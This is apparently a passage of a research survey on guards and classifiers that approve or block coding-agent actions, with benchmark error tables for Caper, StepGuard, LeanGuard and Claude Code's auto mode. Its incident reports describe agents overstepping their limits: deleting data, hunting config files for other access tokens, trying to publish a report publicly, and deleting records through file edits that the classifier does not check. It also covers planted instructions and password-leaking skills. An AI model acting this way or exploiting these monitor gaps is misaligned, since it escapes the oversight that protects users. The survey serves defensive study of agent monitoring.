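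The approver did best when it read only the command and the observed effects, with one task ending in harm, compared with eight when it also read the dialogue. This may be because a user's request can make damage look intended. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, an agent saw a deployment tool delete the source folder and accepted this as normal for a deployment.

When the report left out the text of the changes, the number of tasks with harm rose from 8 to 14. The whole increase came from tools that overwrote a file, because the report then showed only that the file's size had changed.

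When a less capable approver received the report, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of harmed tasks rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Observing the effects therefore reduced both errors only when the approver was good enough to judge them.

### Comparison with existing blockers

Wu and colleagues also ran five existing blockers that judge a command from text. CARE uses fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a language model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are language models trained as guards. The fifth is auto mode, the permission system in Claude Code.

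| Blocker | Harmful command blocked | Safe twin blocked | Dangerous tasks harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

The first two columns of figures are almost identical for all five text-based blockers, as the argument about the two Makefiles predicts.

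TS-Guard did worse than no approver. It blocked 39% of the commands the agent proposed, but rarely the harmful one. Some of the blocked commands may have been attempts to inspect the tool before running it, in which case the false blocks made the agent less careful.

The researchers measured the 62.7% for auto mode by running the official program with its own rules and instructions, but with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so it is not the error rate of the product Anthropic sells. Anthropic's own model might have stopped more of the harmful commands, but only by stopping more of the safe twins too. In a fairer comparison, the researchers replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper and kept the agent and the approver's model the same. The share of harmed tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

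In one of these tasks, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because the project had no backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script.

The second benchmark, *SABER* (2026), contains reasonable requests that become harmful because of something in the workspace. On the 682 tasks that need only a shell, 19.7% ended in harm without an approver, 14.8% to 18.8% with the text-based blockers, and 6.7% with Caper. These tasks have no matching safe versions, so we can't tell how many of the blocks were false. Caper stopped at least one command in 79% of the tasks, and the share the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. Some of that drop may be correct, since the agent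 should decline a task it can't do safely. But the false-block rate of 1.0% applies only to tools that do exactly what the user asked.

### Showing the effects to the agent afterwards

YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, uses the same kind of evidence differently. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user commits them. After each command it shows the agent which files have changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks with hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as part of the job, which left the user to catch them at the final review. No real users took part, so the test doesn't show how often users would catch such damage.

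Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% ended in harm. Harm occurred in 3 of the 66 runs where the agent went back to an earlier state, and in 33 of the 36 where it never did. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the tasks, compared with 60.8% under Caper. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent has to judge the effects before the changes become permanent.

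The comparison doesn't fully separate timing from ability, because the agent judged its own work with YoloFS, while Caper used a different model as the approver. The less capable approver, which saw the effects before the commit, left 33.3% of the tasks harmed, almost the same as YoloFS. The test also omitted the user's final review, which is part of YoloFS's design.

With YoloFS, 21.2% of the SABER tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approver, a difference that could be due to chance. YoloFS can ask the user before a program reads a protected file, but the version in this test blocked nothing, so it couldn't stop passwords from leaking.

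### When the hidden fact is permission

A report of effects doesn't help when the harmless and harmful actions have the same effects. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes pairs of identical commands that differ only in why the agent is reading a secret, or only in whether the user gave permission.

*Influence Is Not Authority* tests a signal that some guardrails use to detect planted instructions. To estimate how strongly the user's request supports a proposed action, the guardrail removes the request and measures how a language model's predicted likelihood of the action changes. It does the same for text from tools. The score is the request's support minus the tool text's support, so a low score suggests that the tool text is driving the action.

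Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user may supply her account number, or the agent may have to look it up with a banking tool. Either way, the user has authorised the same transfer. The researchers built 24 cases like this, covering bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and new members of a chat group. They also made matched versions in which the user had not authorised the action, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice.

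Letting the tool supply the account number made the authorised action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both Llama and Gemma as the scoring model. With Llama, the score dropped by 1.18 on average. The unauthorised action scored only 0.53 lower than the authorised one that relied on a tool, so the signal responds less to attacks than to an ordinary lookup.

No threshold on such a score separates the two groups well:

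| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions missed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, threshold at zero | 62.5% | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| Llama, no harmless case flagged | 0.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma, threshold at zero | 72.9% | 8.3% | 81.3% |
| Gemma, no harmless case flagged | 0.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The sums are below 100%, so the score carries a little information about permission. The figures are rough because the 48 unauthorised actions for each model come from only 24 constructed cases, and the researchers found the thresholds after seeing the scores. A threshold that flags no harmless actions in this sample might flag some in a new one. The researchers also reconstructed the score from a published description because its developers hadn't released the code.

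AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to the text that influenced an action, did better when the outside text agreed with the user. It flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, so a planted instruction could stop the user's own request as well as the attacker's.

The same study followed what happened after a block, using another guardrail, AttriGuard, in repeated runs of 14 tasks. In the runs with contradictory text, AttriGuard stopped 13 unauthorised actions, and the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of those cases. It also stopped 9 authorised actions, and the user never got the result in any of them. The numbers are small, but they show that a false block can make the whole task fail, not just force a retry.

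Guards do much better when they can read the record of who permitted what. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the action fixed in each scenario and changes only the evidence of permission, such as whether a manager has withdrawn an employee's authority to issue refunds. Two of eight guards made no errors on 160 cases, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which couldn't tell Wu and colleagues' dangerous tools from their safe counterparts. Three others still allowed some forbidden actions and refused some permitted ones. In a separate test with the formal rules of access-control software, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests.

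A precise statement of what the user wants can also replace the guard's judgement. In *RuntimeTickets*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) built 60 pairs of agent skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load). One malicious skill emails a report to the right person, as the user asked, then sends the same person a file of passwords. A list of approved addresses can't catch this, and using one let 75% of attempted attacks through. When Gao and colleagues instead checked the recipient, the content and the total amount of every transmission against the task, no attempted attack succeeded and no harmless run failed. But each task came with an exact specification of what the agent should send and to whom, which a request like "clean up old branches" doesn't provide.

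### Effects that a trial run misses

Caper's evidence covers only what happens inside the container. The command `terraform destroy`, which deleted Grigorev's database, acts on servers elsewhere. In a container without network access, it would fail to connect, and the report would show the attempt but not what the command would have deleted. Wu and colleagues suggest routing the traffic to a substitute server that records each request and returns a placeholder. A program that depends on the real response might behave differently than usual.

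Undoing a command can also be incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that restoring files but not the memory of running programs leaves the two inconsistent. Caper restores only the files and starts a new container, so a test server that the agent had left running before the block would have to start again.

Caper keeps the result of the trial run, so the changes it approves are the ones the approver saw. This is little evidence of what the same tool will do the next time it runs. A script could wait for a certain date, detect that it is in a container, or spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who does any of this.

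### How often such pairs occur in practice

Matched pairs can show that a blocker lacks a fact and that supplying it helps, but not how often the fact is missing in ordinary work. Wu and colleagues made half of their paired tasks dangerous and designed the two tasks in each pair to look alike. In real use, a blocker may be able to recognize most harmful commands from the command alone, or hardly any.

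If one command in 1,000 were harmful, and Caper stopped 84.3% of harmful commands and 1.0% of harmless ones, it would make about 12 false stops for every correct one. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.2% to 5.3%, and at 5.3% Caper would make about 63 false stops for every correct one. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 102 safe twins are variations on 13 projects and each ran only once.

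Such cases appear in public reports. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 52 of them, part of the cause was a filter that judged the text of a command instead of its effects. In 31, a person had approved an action after seeing a prompt that didn't make the action's effects clear. People rarely report commands that worked, so these counts can't give a rate. Estimating one would require a log of ordinary agent sessions in which someone has checked what each command did.

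## Experiments: where language-model guards err

Matched pairs show what a guard does when it lacks the deciding fact. Guards also make mistakes when that fact is in the text they read, and more information won't fix those. Several benchmark studies examine a guard's mistakes in enough detail to show, at least roughly, which come from missing information and which from poor judgement.

### What StepGuard got wrong

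Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, classified a guard's errors by hand. StepGuard is a small language model that reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed tool call, then judges whether the call is safe. It can also judge a completed run. On average, it judged 84.8% of proposed actions correctly across two benchmarks and 83.0% of completed runs across three. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 83.0%.

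The researchers gave each of StepGuard's 575 errors one main cause:

| Cause of the false block | Number out of 307 |
|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 (43.6%) |
| Suspicious input that the agent handled safely | 79 (25.7%) |
| Poor workflow mistaken for a danger | 64 (20.8%) |
| External action that the user had authorised | 10 (3.3%) |
| Wide scope that the user had authorised | 5 (1.6%) |
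| Other | 15 (4.9%) |

The 268 misses had these causes:

| What the guard missed | Number out of 268 |
|---|---|
| Malicious intent | 53 (19.8%) |
| Misunderstood or malicious tool | 47 (17.5%) |
| Breach of authorisation or privacy | 47 (17.5%) |
| Risk spread over several steps | 47 (17.5%) |
| Planted instruction that depends on context | 44 (16.4%) |
| False or harmful content | 18 (6.7%) |
| Other | 12 (4.5%) |

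Most of the false blocks look like poor judgement rather than a result of missing facts. When an agent receives a suspicious input, the record usually shows what it did next. In one example, a user asks for a trading signal on Tesla shares and adds a fake system note telling the agent to announce a fraud investigation. The agent ignores the note and publishes the real signal. StepGuard judged this case correctly, but in 79 others it blocked an agent that had handled such an input safely. The 64 cases of clumsy or irrelevant work don't seem to involve missing facts either.

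The 134 sensitive tools are harder to sort because Zheng and colleagues' categories don't record whether the deciding fact was in the text. A payment may be harmless because the user asked for it, which the guard can read, or because of an arrangement the guard can't see. Zheng and colleagues think the model gives too much weight to which tool the agent uses and too little to whether the user authorised it.

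The misses have more varied causes. Some involve a tool that does something other than its description suggests, which is close to the Makefile problem, and some breaches of authorisation may depend on permissions missing from the record. But in one published miss, the agent submitted work under another person's name, and the false name was visible to the guard. The guard checked for planted instructions, leaked data and damage, found none, and allowed the submission.

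Judging by the accuracy on each benchmark, about three quarters of the 575 errors were on completed runs, where the guard could also read the results of the agent's actions. A blocker has to decide before it can see any results, so missing information probably causes a larger share of its errors than it does in this sample.

### Different mistakes on the same cases

Zheng and colleagues also measured other models' errors:

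| Model | Harmless cases blocked | Harmful cases missed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 73.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 57.7% | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| TS-Guard | 5.6% | 25.3% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (not trained as a guard) | 1.1% | 77.8% | 78.9% |

TS-Guard's result shows that missing information accounts for at most about 31 percentage points of each model's summed error rates on these cases, so roughly half or more of every other model's sum came from poor judgement. On Wu and colleagues' matched pairs, where the command's text wasn't enough to decide whether to block it, TS-Guard's error rates added up to 100%.

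Adjusting a guard's balance between false blocks and misses mostly trades one error for the other. After its first training stage, StepGuard blocked 30.7% of harmless cases and missed 8.9% of harmful ones. The second stage gave extra weight to whichever class the model got wrong more often. False blocks fell to 21.6% but misses rose to 13.6%, so the sum of the two rates fell only from 39.6% to 35.2%.

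A better judging procedure can do more. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) compares a guard that makes one broad check, whether the action matches the user's request, with one that makes three narrower checks: whether the tool suits the current subtask, whether values such as the amount and the recipient come from the request or an earlier result, and whether the request supports a different action equally well. The model makes the last check without seeing the proposed action, so it can't simply find reasons for that action.

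These are averages over 11 language models on two benchmarks:

| | One broad question | Three narrow questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: harmful runs missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: harmless runs stopped | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: harmful runs missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: successful runs stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The increase in false blocks on Agent-SafetyBench could be due to chance, since only 34 of its runs were harmless. Combining the three questions in a single prompt also reduced misses, but it stopped 36.8% of the successful WorkBench runs. The three-step guard also uses a statement of the agent's plan, which GPT-5 reconstructed from the record, so some of the improvement may come from that statement.

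The Agent-SafetyBench cases mostly involve unclear requests. For example, a user may ask an agent to "handle" a payment request without saying whether to pay or decline it. A guard can't know which the user wanted, but it can notice that the request is unclear. She and colleagues counted acting on a guess as an error, so a guard could get these cases right by stopping the agent and asking the user.

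### Blocking what the guard cannot assess

Sankar and colleagues made this a general rule in LeanGuard, their blocker for customer-service and other agents. Each tool has a written description of what its calls can do. If the blocker can't work out a call's effect from that description, it stops the call.

LeanGuard was tested on DTap, a benchmark of simulated attacks and harmless tasks. Outside the medical tasks, 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks had an unknown effect, compared with 15% of those it stopped during harmless tasks. Many of these calls were general shell commands, and others were share purchases or sales with no stated price.

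With the whole blocker in place, the success rate of direct attacks, which give the agent malicious instructions outright, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. For attacks hidden in material the agent reads, it fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The rule about unknown effects caused little of that loss. The researchers had given the agents permission to read data but not to change it. They examined 1,918 harmless cases that agents completed without the blocker and failed with it, and recorded the first stop in each:

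| First stop | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refusal to register a patient | 992 |
| No permission or approval for a change | 810 |
| Unknown effect | 67 |
| Other missing or invalid information | 36 |
| None (the runs differed by chance) | 13 |

The 67 may undercount the cases lost to the rule, because a case that first failed for lack of permission might have run into an unknown effect later. In finance, the rule was the first obstacle in 60 of the 149 lost cases.

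The missing permissions also explain much of the protection. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the blocker had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the text of the agent's reply. The telephone-company tasks are better evidence that blocking can protect with little loss of harmless work, because they rarely require changes. Agents completed about 75% of the harmless tasks in that group with or without the blocker, while the blocker cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%.

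An unknown effect was also a poor sign of an attack. The researchers checked which calls LeanGuard would have stopped in runs without it. The first such call had an unknown effect in 4.3% of attack runs and 5.6% of harmless runs, so stopping calls with unknown effects would interrupt harmless runs at a slightly higher rate than attack runs.

The rule causes no needless stops when engineers can describe every tool. In the customer-service tests on another benchmark, τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped no calls for this reason. Agents succeeded at 72.7% of tasks without the blocker and 70.9% with it when they received an explanation for each stop, a difference that could be chance. When the blocker refused calls without explanation, they succeeded at 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be chance.

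### Telling a reviewer that mistakes are costly

An operator who wants a stricter guard might tell it that missing a harm is a serious error. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on language models that review code patches. Approving a patch is much like approving an action, since the reviewer must accept or reject a proposed change without seeing the result.

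The researchers took 360 issues from Python projects and chose two patches for each, one that passed the project's tests and one that failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the patches, giving 15,792 responses in total. They could read the issue, the patch and the surrounding code but couldn't run anything. In the main comparison, they also saw a verdict of "warning" or "clear" from a separate monitoring model.

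Each reviewer judged the same patches under two sets of instructions. Under the first, both errors were equally harmful, and the reviewer was to reject any patch with at least a 50% chance of failing. Under the second, accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which lowers the threshold to 9.1%. The evidence was identical, so the estimated probability of failure should have stayed the same.

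When the costs changed, the reviewers' estimates moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. Much of this was ordinary variation between runs. In a smaller test, changing the costs moved the estimates only 2.0 to 6.8 points more than repeating the same prompt did, and for DeepSeek the difference could be chance.

More worryingly, three of the reviewers in a controlled comparison lowered their estimates by 7 to 10 points on average when told that bad patches were expensive. Lower estimates make it easier for bad patches to pass. Grok's estimates barely changed. When the monitor's verdict was "clear", Mistral gave exactly the printed threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of the 80 matching cases with equal costs.

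The table shows the average loss per issue when accepting a bad patch costs 10 and rejecting a good one costs 1. Rejecting both patches costs exactly 1:

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions | Threshold applied in code to the same estimates | Threshold applied in code to estimates made under equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
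| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than rejecting everything. Applying the threshold in code made little difference, so the estimates were the main problem. Using the estimates made under equal costs removed most of the excess loss, but mostly because the code then rejected at least 97% of patches.

### Why the repaired reviewer accepted nothing

Kudum and colleagues' full repair separates the estimate from the decision. The reviewer estimates the probability of failure without being told about the costs, thresholds or decision. Code then corrects the estimate using 160 other issues with known results, combines it with the monitor's score, and applies the threshold. With equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches, and its loss per issue was between 0.69 and 0.85, lower than the loss from accepting or rejecting every patch. At a cost ratio of 10 to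 1, it rejected every patch.

Half the patches in the test were bad, so each had a 50% chance of failing before any evidence was considered. Lowering that chance below 9.1% requires evidence more than ten times as common among good patches as among bad ones. The monitor cleared 65% of the good patches and 45.5% of the bad ones, so a clearance lowers the chance of failure only to about 41%. The reviewers' estimates weren't much stronger evidence. GPT-5.5 rated the bad patch as riskier than the good one in 73.5% of pairs, and Mistral did so in 54.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With evidence this weak, it was sensible to reject every patch.

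Poor judgement explains part of the weakness, since GPT-5.5 did much better than Mistral with the same text. Missing information may explain some of the rest, because none of the reviewers could run the tests used to determine which patches were good.

The result also depends on the base rate, so the same weak evidence can justify blocking every patch or none. If only 5% of patches were bad and the monitor were just as accurate, the probability of failure would be about 3.6% after "clear" and 7.6% after "warning". Both are below the 9.1% threshold, so a system using the monitor's verdict alone would accept every patch.

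### What benchmark rates leave out

Benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of harmful cases than ordinary work does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or malfunctioning agents. Between 16% and 86% of the test cases were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector they tested themselves scored a random attacked run above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would still raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. These detectors examine finished runs, but a blocker's share of false alarms also grows as harmful actions become rarer.

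A detector's alerts can be mostly correct almost entirely because failures are common in the test set. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's alerts were correct, but 87% of the runs were failures. The best detector in *StepShield* (2026) catches 95.4% of misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts are correct when 8.1% of agents misbehave, as in the test set, but fewer than 2% would be correct if one in 1,000 did.

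Accuracy also counts every error equally, however much harm it does. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of agents that encounter planted instructions, StepGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 21.2% to 9.3% and the share of harmless tasks completed from 73.3% to 66.7%. If one run in 1,000 encountered such an attack, the guard would be worth using only if a successful attack did more than about 550 times as much harm as an unfinished task.

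A guard that blocks everything can even score higher than a more selective one on some metrics. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks models to read the early steps of a run and predict whether it will end in an unethical act, as half of the runs do. Its F1 score combines the share of unethical runs caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Answering "unethical" every time scores 0.667, while three models built as guards scored between 0.175 and 0.261.

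The labels in that benchmark also depend on information the guard cannot see. A language model wrote each unethical run to serve a hidden objective, and the researchers then removed wording that revealed it. People who read only the early steps scored 0.907, so the remaining text still contained useful clues. But that figure excludes participants who scored below 0.3, and the remaining readers agreed only moderately with each other.

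Other benchmarks have the same problem in less obvious forms. She et al. counted a WorkBench run as harmful if the agent made a change that wasn't in the reference solution, which the guard never saw. Kudum et al. took their labels from tests that the reviewers couldn't run. In one pair, the patches changed the program identically and differed only in auxiliary files, yet one passed and the other failed. A guard's errors on such cases may come from lacking information the labeller had, so better judgement wouldn't necessarily remove them.

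The labeler can also have less information than the guard. Sankar and colleagues had a language model check the calls that LeanGuard allowed in the customer-service tests, and the model flagged 182 as violations. In 37 of them, LeanGuard had relied on records unavailable to the model, such as one showing that a customer's phone was abroad when the agent switched on roaming. Another 71 were disputes over consent, in which LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation and the model had only the conversation. Some of those confirmations were wrong because another language model had generated them.

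## Measurements in use: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode provides some evidence of how often a blocker interrupts ordinary work, which benchmarks can't show. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a language model separate from the agent, approves or blocks actions that the user would otherwise have to approve one by one. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and published error rates measured partly on its own employees' sessions. In August it made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Outside researchers have twice tested auto mode on requests that don't state what the user permits.

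### Three tiers of permission

Many actions never reach the classifier. The first tier allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and any commands the user has set rules to always allow. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because a Python script can do almost anything. It keeps narrow rules, such as one allowing `npm test`, which runs a project's tests.

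The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder because the user can review them through version control. The classifier in the third tier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project, and the launch of subagents, which do part of the main agent's work.

The first two tiers save time by assuming that certain actions are harmless. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project has defined under that name, so a rule that always allows it has the same weakness as one that always allows `make clean`. Anthropic's settings guide, *Configure auto mode*, warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive command through unseen. Users can send these commands to the classifier too, which adds a short wait to each one.

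### A fast filter and a slower second look

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer on whether to block, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the model reads the same material again with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first reading.

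A harmful action that gets past stage one runs without further review, so stage two can remove false blocks but can't catch harmful actions that stage one missed. The two stages together therefore miss at least as many harmful actions as stage one alone.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, with some exceptions, and direct it to judge an action by its real effect instead of its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the script, which it can do because the script's text is in an earlier tool call. It can't do this for a script that came with the project, which is why auto mode couldn't tell Wu and colleagues' harmful tools from the safe versions.

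### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose because it could lead the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool results because they could contain planted instructions.

The classifier can often judge an action without them. Suppose the agent reads a file containing an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website. The classifier never sees the file, but it sees the agent trying to send passwords to an outside address without a request from the user, which is reason enough to block.

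Anthropic compared different inputs for the classifier on real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it perform worse. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. Showing the classifier only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested, because it could not distinguish a deletion the user asked for from one the agent chose itself. Anthropic chose to use user messages and tool calls. It published no figures for the comparison.

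The classifier loses some useful information this way. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

Subagents create a similar problem, because a subagent receives its instructions from the main agent. If the classifier treated those instructions as the user's, anything the main agent asked for would count as authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check each task before a subagent starts. The classifier also reviews the subagent's work at the end, but by then it can only add a warning to the results.

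### Three incidents and the fact missing from each

Anthropic's incident log has examples of facts that are missing from the classifier's input when it has to decide whether to block an action. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent guessed which job the user meant, and the missing fact was who owned that job.

In another case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The purpose of each token was hidden, and using one issued for a different task could give the agent access the user never meant it to have.

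Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the third case. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier couldn't determine whether the report was confidential, so it blocked the attempt to publish, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

Auto mode's rules call for a block in all three cases, even though the missing fact might have shown the action to be harmless. Under these rules, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This resembles worst-case blocking, except that the worst case assumed is about the user's permission instead of the action's effects. If the job did belong to the user, this is a false block.

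### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real harmful actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

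The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first one flags. It also clears about 11% of the harmful ones.

The 17% corresponds to about 9 of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 8% to 30%. The false-block rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Stage one's 6.6% would be between three and four of the 52 cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

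The 52 cases are also not a random sample of harmful actions. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same cases to tune stage one, which may make the miss rates lower than they would be on new cases. It doesn't say whether the 10,000 tool calls include those that the first two tiers allow automatically. If they do, the classifier blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks.

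In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes submitted for colleagues to review), the classifier could treat this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. It could also treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

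### When stage one alone would be better

Anthropic's choice to add the second stage can be tested with the cost formula, given an assumed base rate. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 are then harmful and 9,990 are harmless:

| | Harms missed | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 10 | 0 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| Stage one alone | 0.7 | 849 |

Using stage one alone would stop about one more harmful action but add about 809 false blocks. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. Of the actions that stage one flags and stage two clears, about one in 780 is harmful.

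If only one of the 10,000 actions is harmful, using stage one alone would stop about 0.1 more harmful actions on average and add about 810 false blocks. That would be worthwhile only if a missed harm were at least about 7,800 times as bad as a false block.

The same method shows when the two-stage classifier is better than no blocker. The best choice depends on how many times worse a missed harm is than a false block:

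| Base rate | No blocker | Both stages | Stage one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | below 5 | 5 to 780 | above 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | below 48 | 48 to 7,800 | above 7,800 |

The upper limits are rough because the gap between 6.6% and 17% comes from only five or six actions. Given how much so small a count can vary by chance, the upper limit at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 could be from about 350 to 2,500. The real base rate is also unknown, since Anthropic published error rates but not how often its agents attempt something harmful.

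An operator could also choose the setting by action, since how bad each kind of mistake is depends on the action. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, these figures would justify using stage one alone for commands that can destroy production data, if losing that data is more than 780 times as bad as a needless retry. They would justify using both stages for all other actions.

### A stress test on ambiguous requests

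*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first published independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests of the kind engineers make when running servers: cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old artifacts or branches. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves something else open, such as which items the agent may touch. A reference answer defines what was permitted.

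The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project folder, which bypass the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

These percentages imply that 142 of the 253 actions were harmful. Of those, 51 were file edits that skipped the classifier, and the classifier allowed 64 of the other 91. Sending every file edit to the classifier would therefore have helped only if the classifier had judged the edits better than it judged the commands.

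It judged the commands no better than chance. It missed about 70% of the harmful actions and blocked 32% of the harmless ones, so its two error rates add up to slightly more than 100%. The sum would be about 100% for a blocker that can't tell the cases apart, as with the two Makefiles.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they tested very different tasks. More than half of the actions in their test were harmful, and the requests left out the limits that made those actions harmful. They also point out that auto mode is built on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the shell. When the usual command for deleting artifacts wasn't available, the agent often edited the files that recorded them, which had the same effect. The miss rate for artifact cleanup was 92.9%.

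### The same tasks after seven months of changes

Anthropic has since added rules that cover some of these cases. The classifier now blocks commands on a shared cluster that would affect more than the user named, such as other people's jobs. It also blocks the deletion of a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Anthropic has loosened other rules. For example, the classifier used to allow pushes only to certain branches of the user's repository, but since version 2.1.211 it has allowed ordinary pushes to almost any branch. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6.

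The classifier still doesn't check edits in the project folder, except for edits to a list of protected files, such as git's internal records and the scripts that run when a terminal opens.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the AmPermBench tasks on Claude Code and two other products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They counted only the actions that each product's classifier judged. Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of 24 harmful actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 harmless ones (37%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 33% to 74%, so these results don't show a clear improvement since April. The classifier's answers also varied between runs. When the researchers submitted the same 24 harmful actions two more times, it allowed 10 and then 16.

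Across the three products, 132 of the 143 harmful actions counted as harmful because they broke a rule that neither the user's request nor any tool output had mentioned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and software component the agent was allowed to touch. They submitted the same actions to Claude Code's classifier again:

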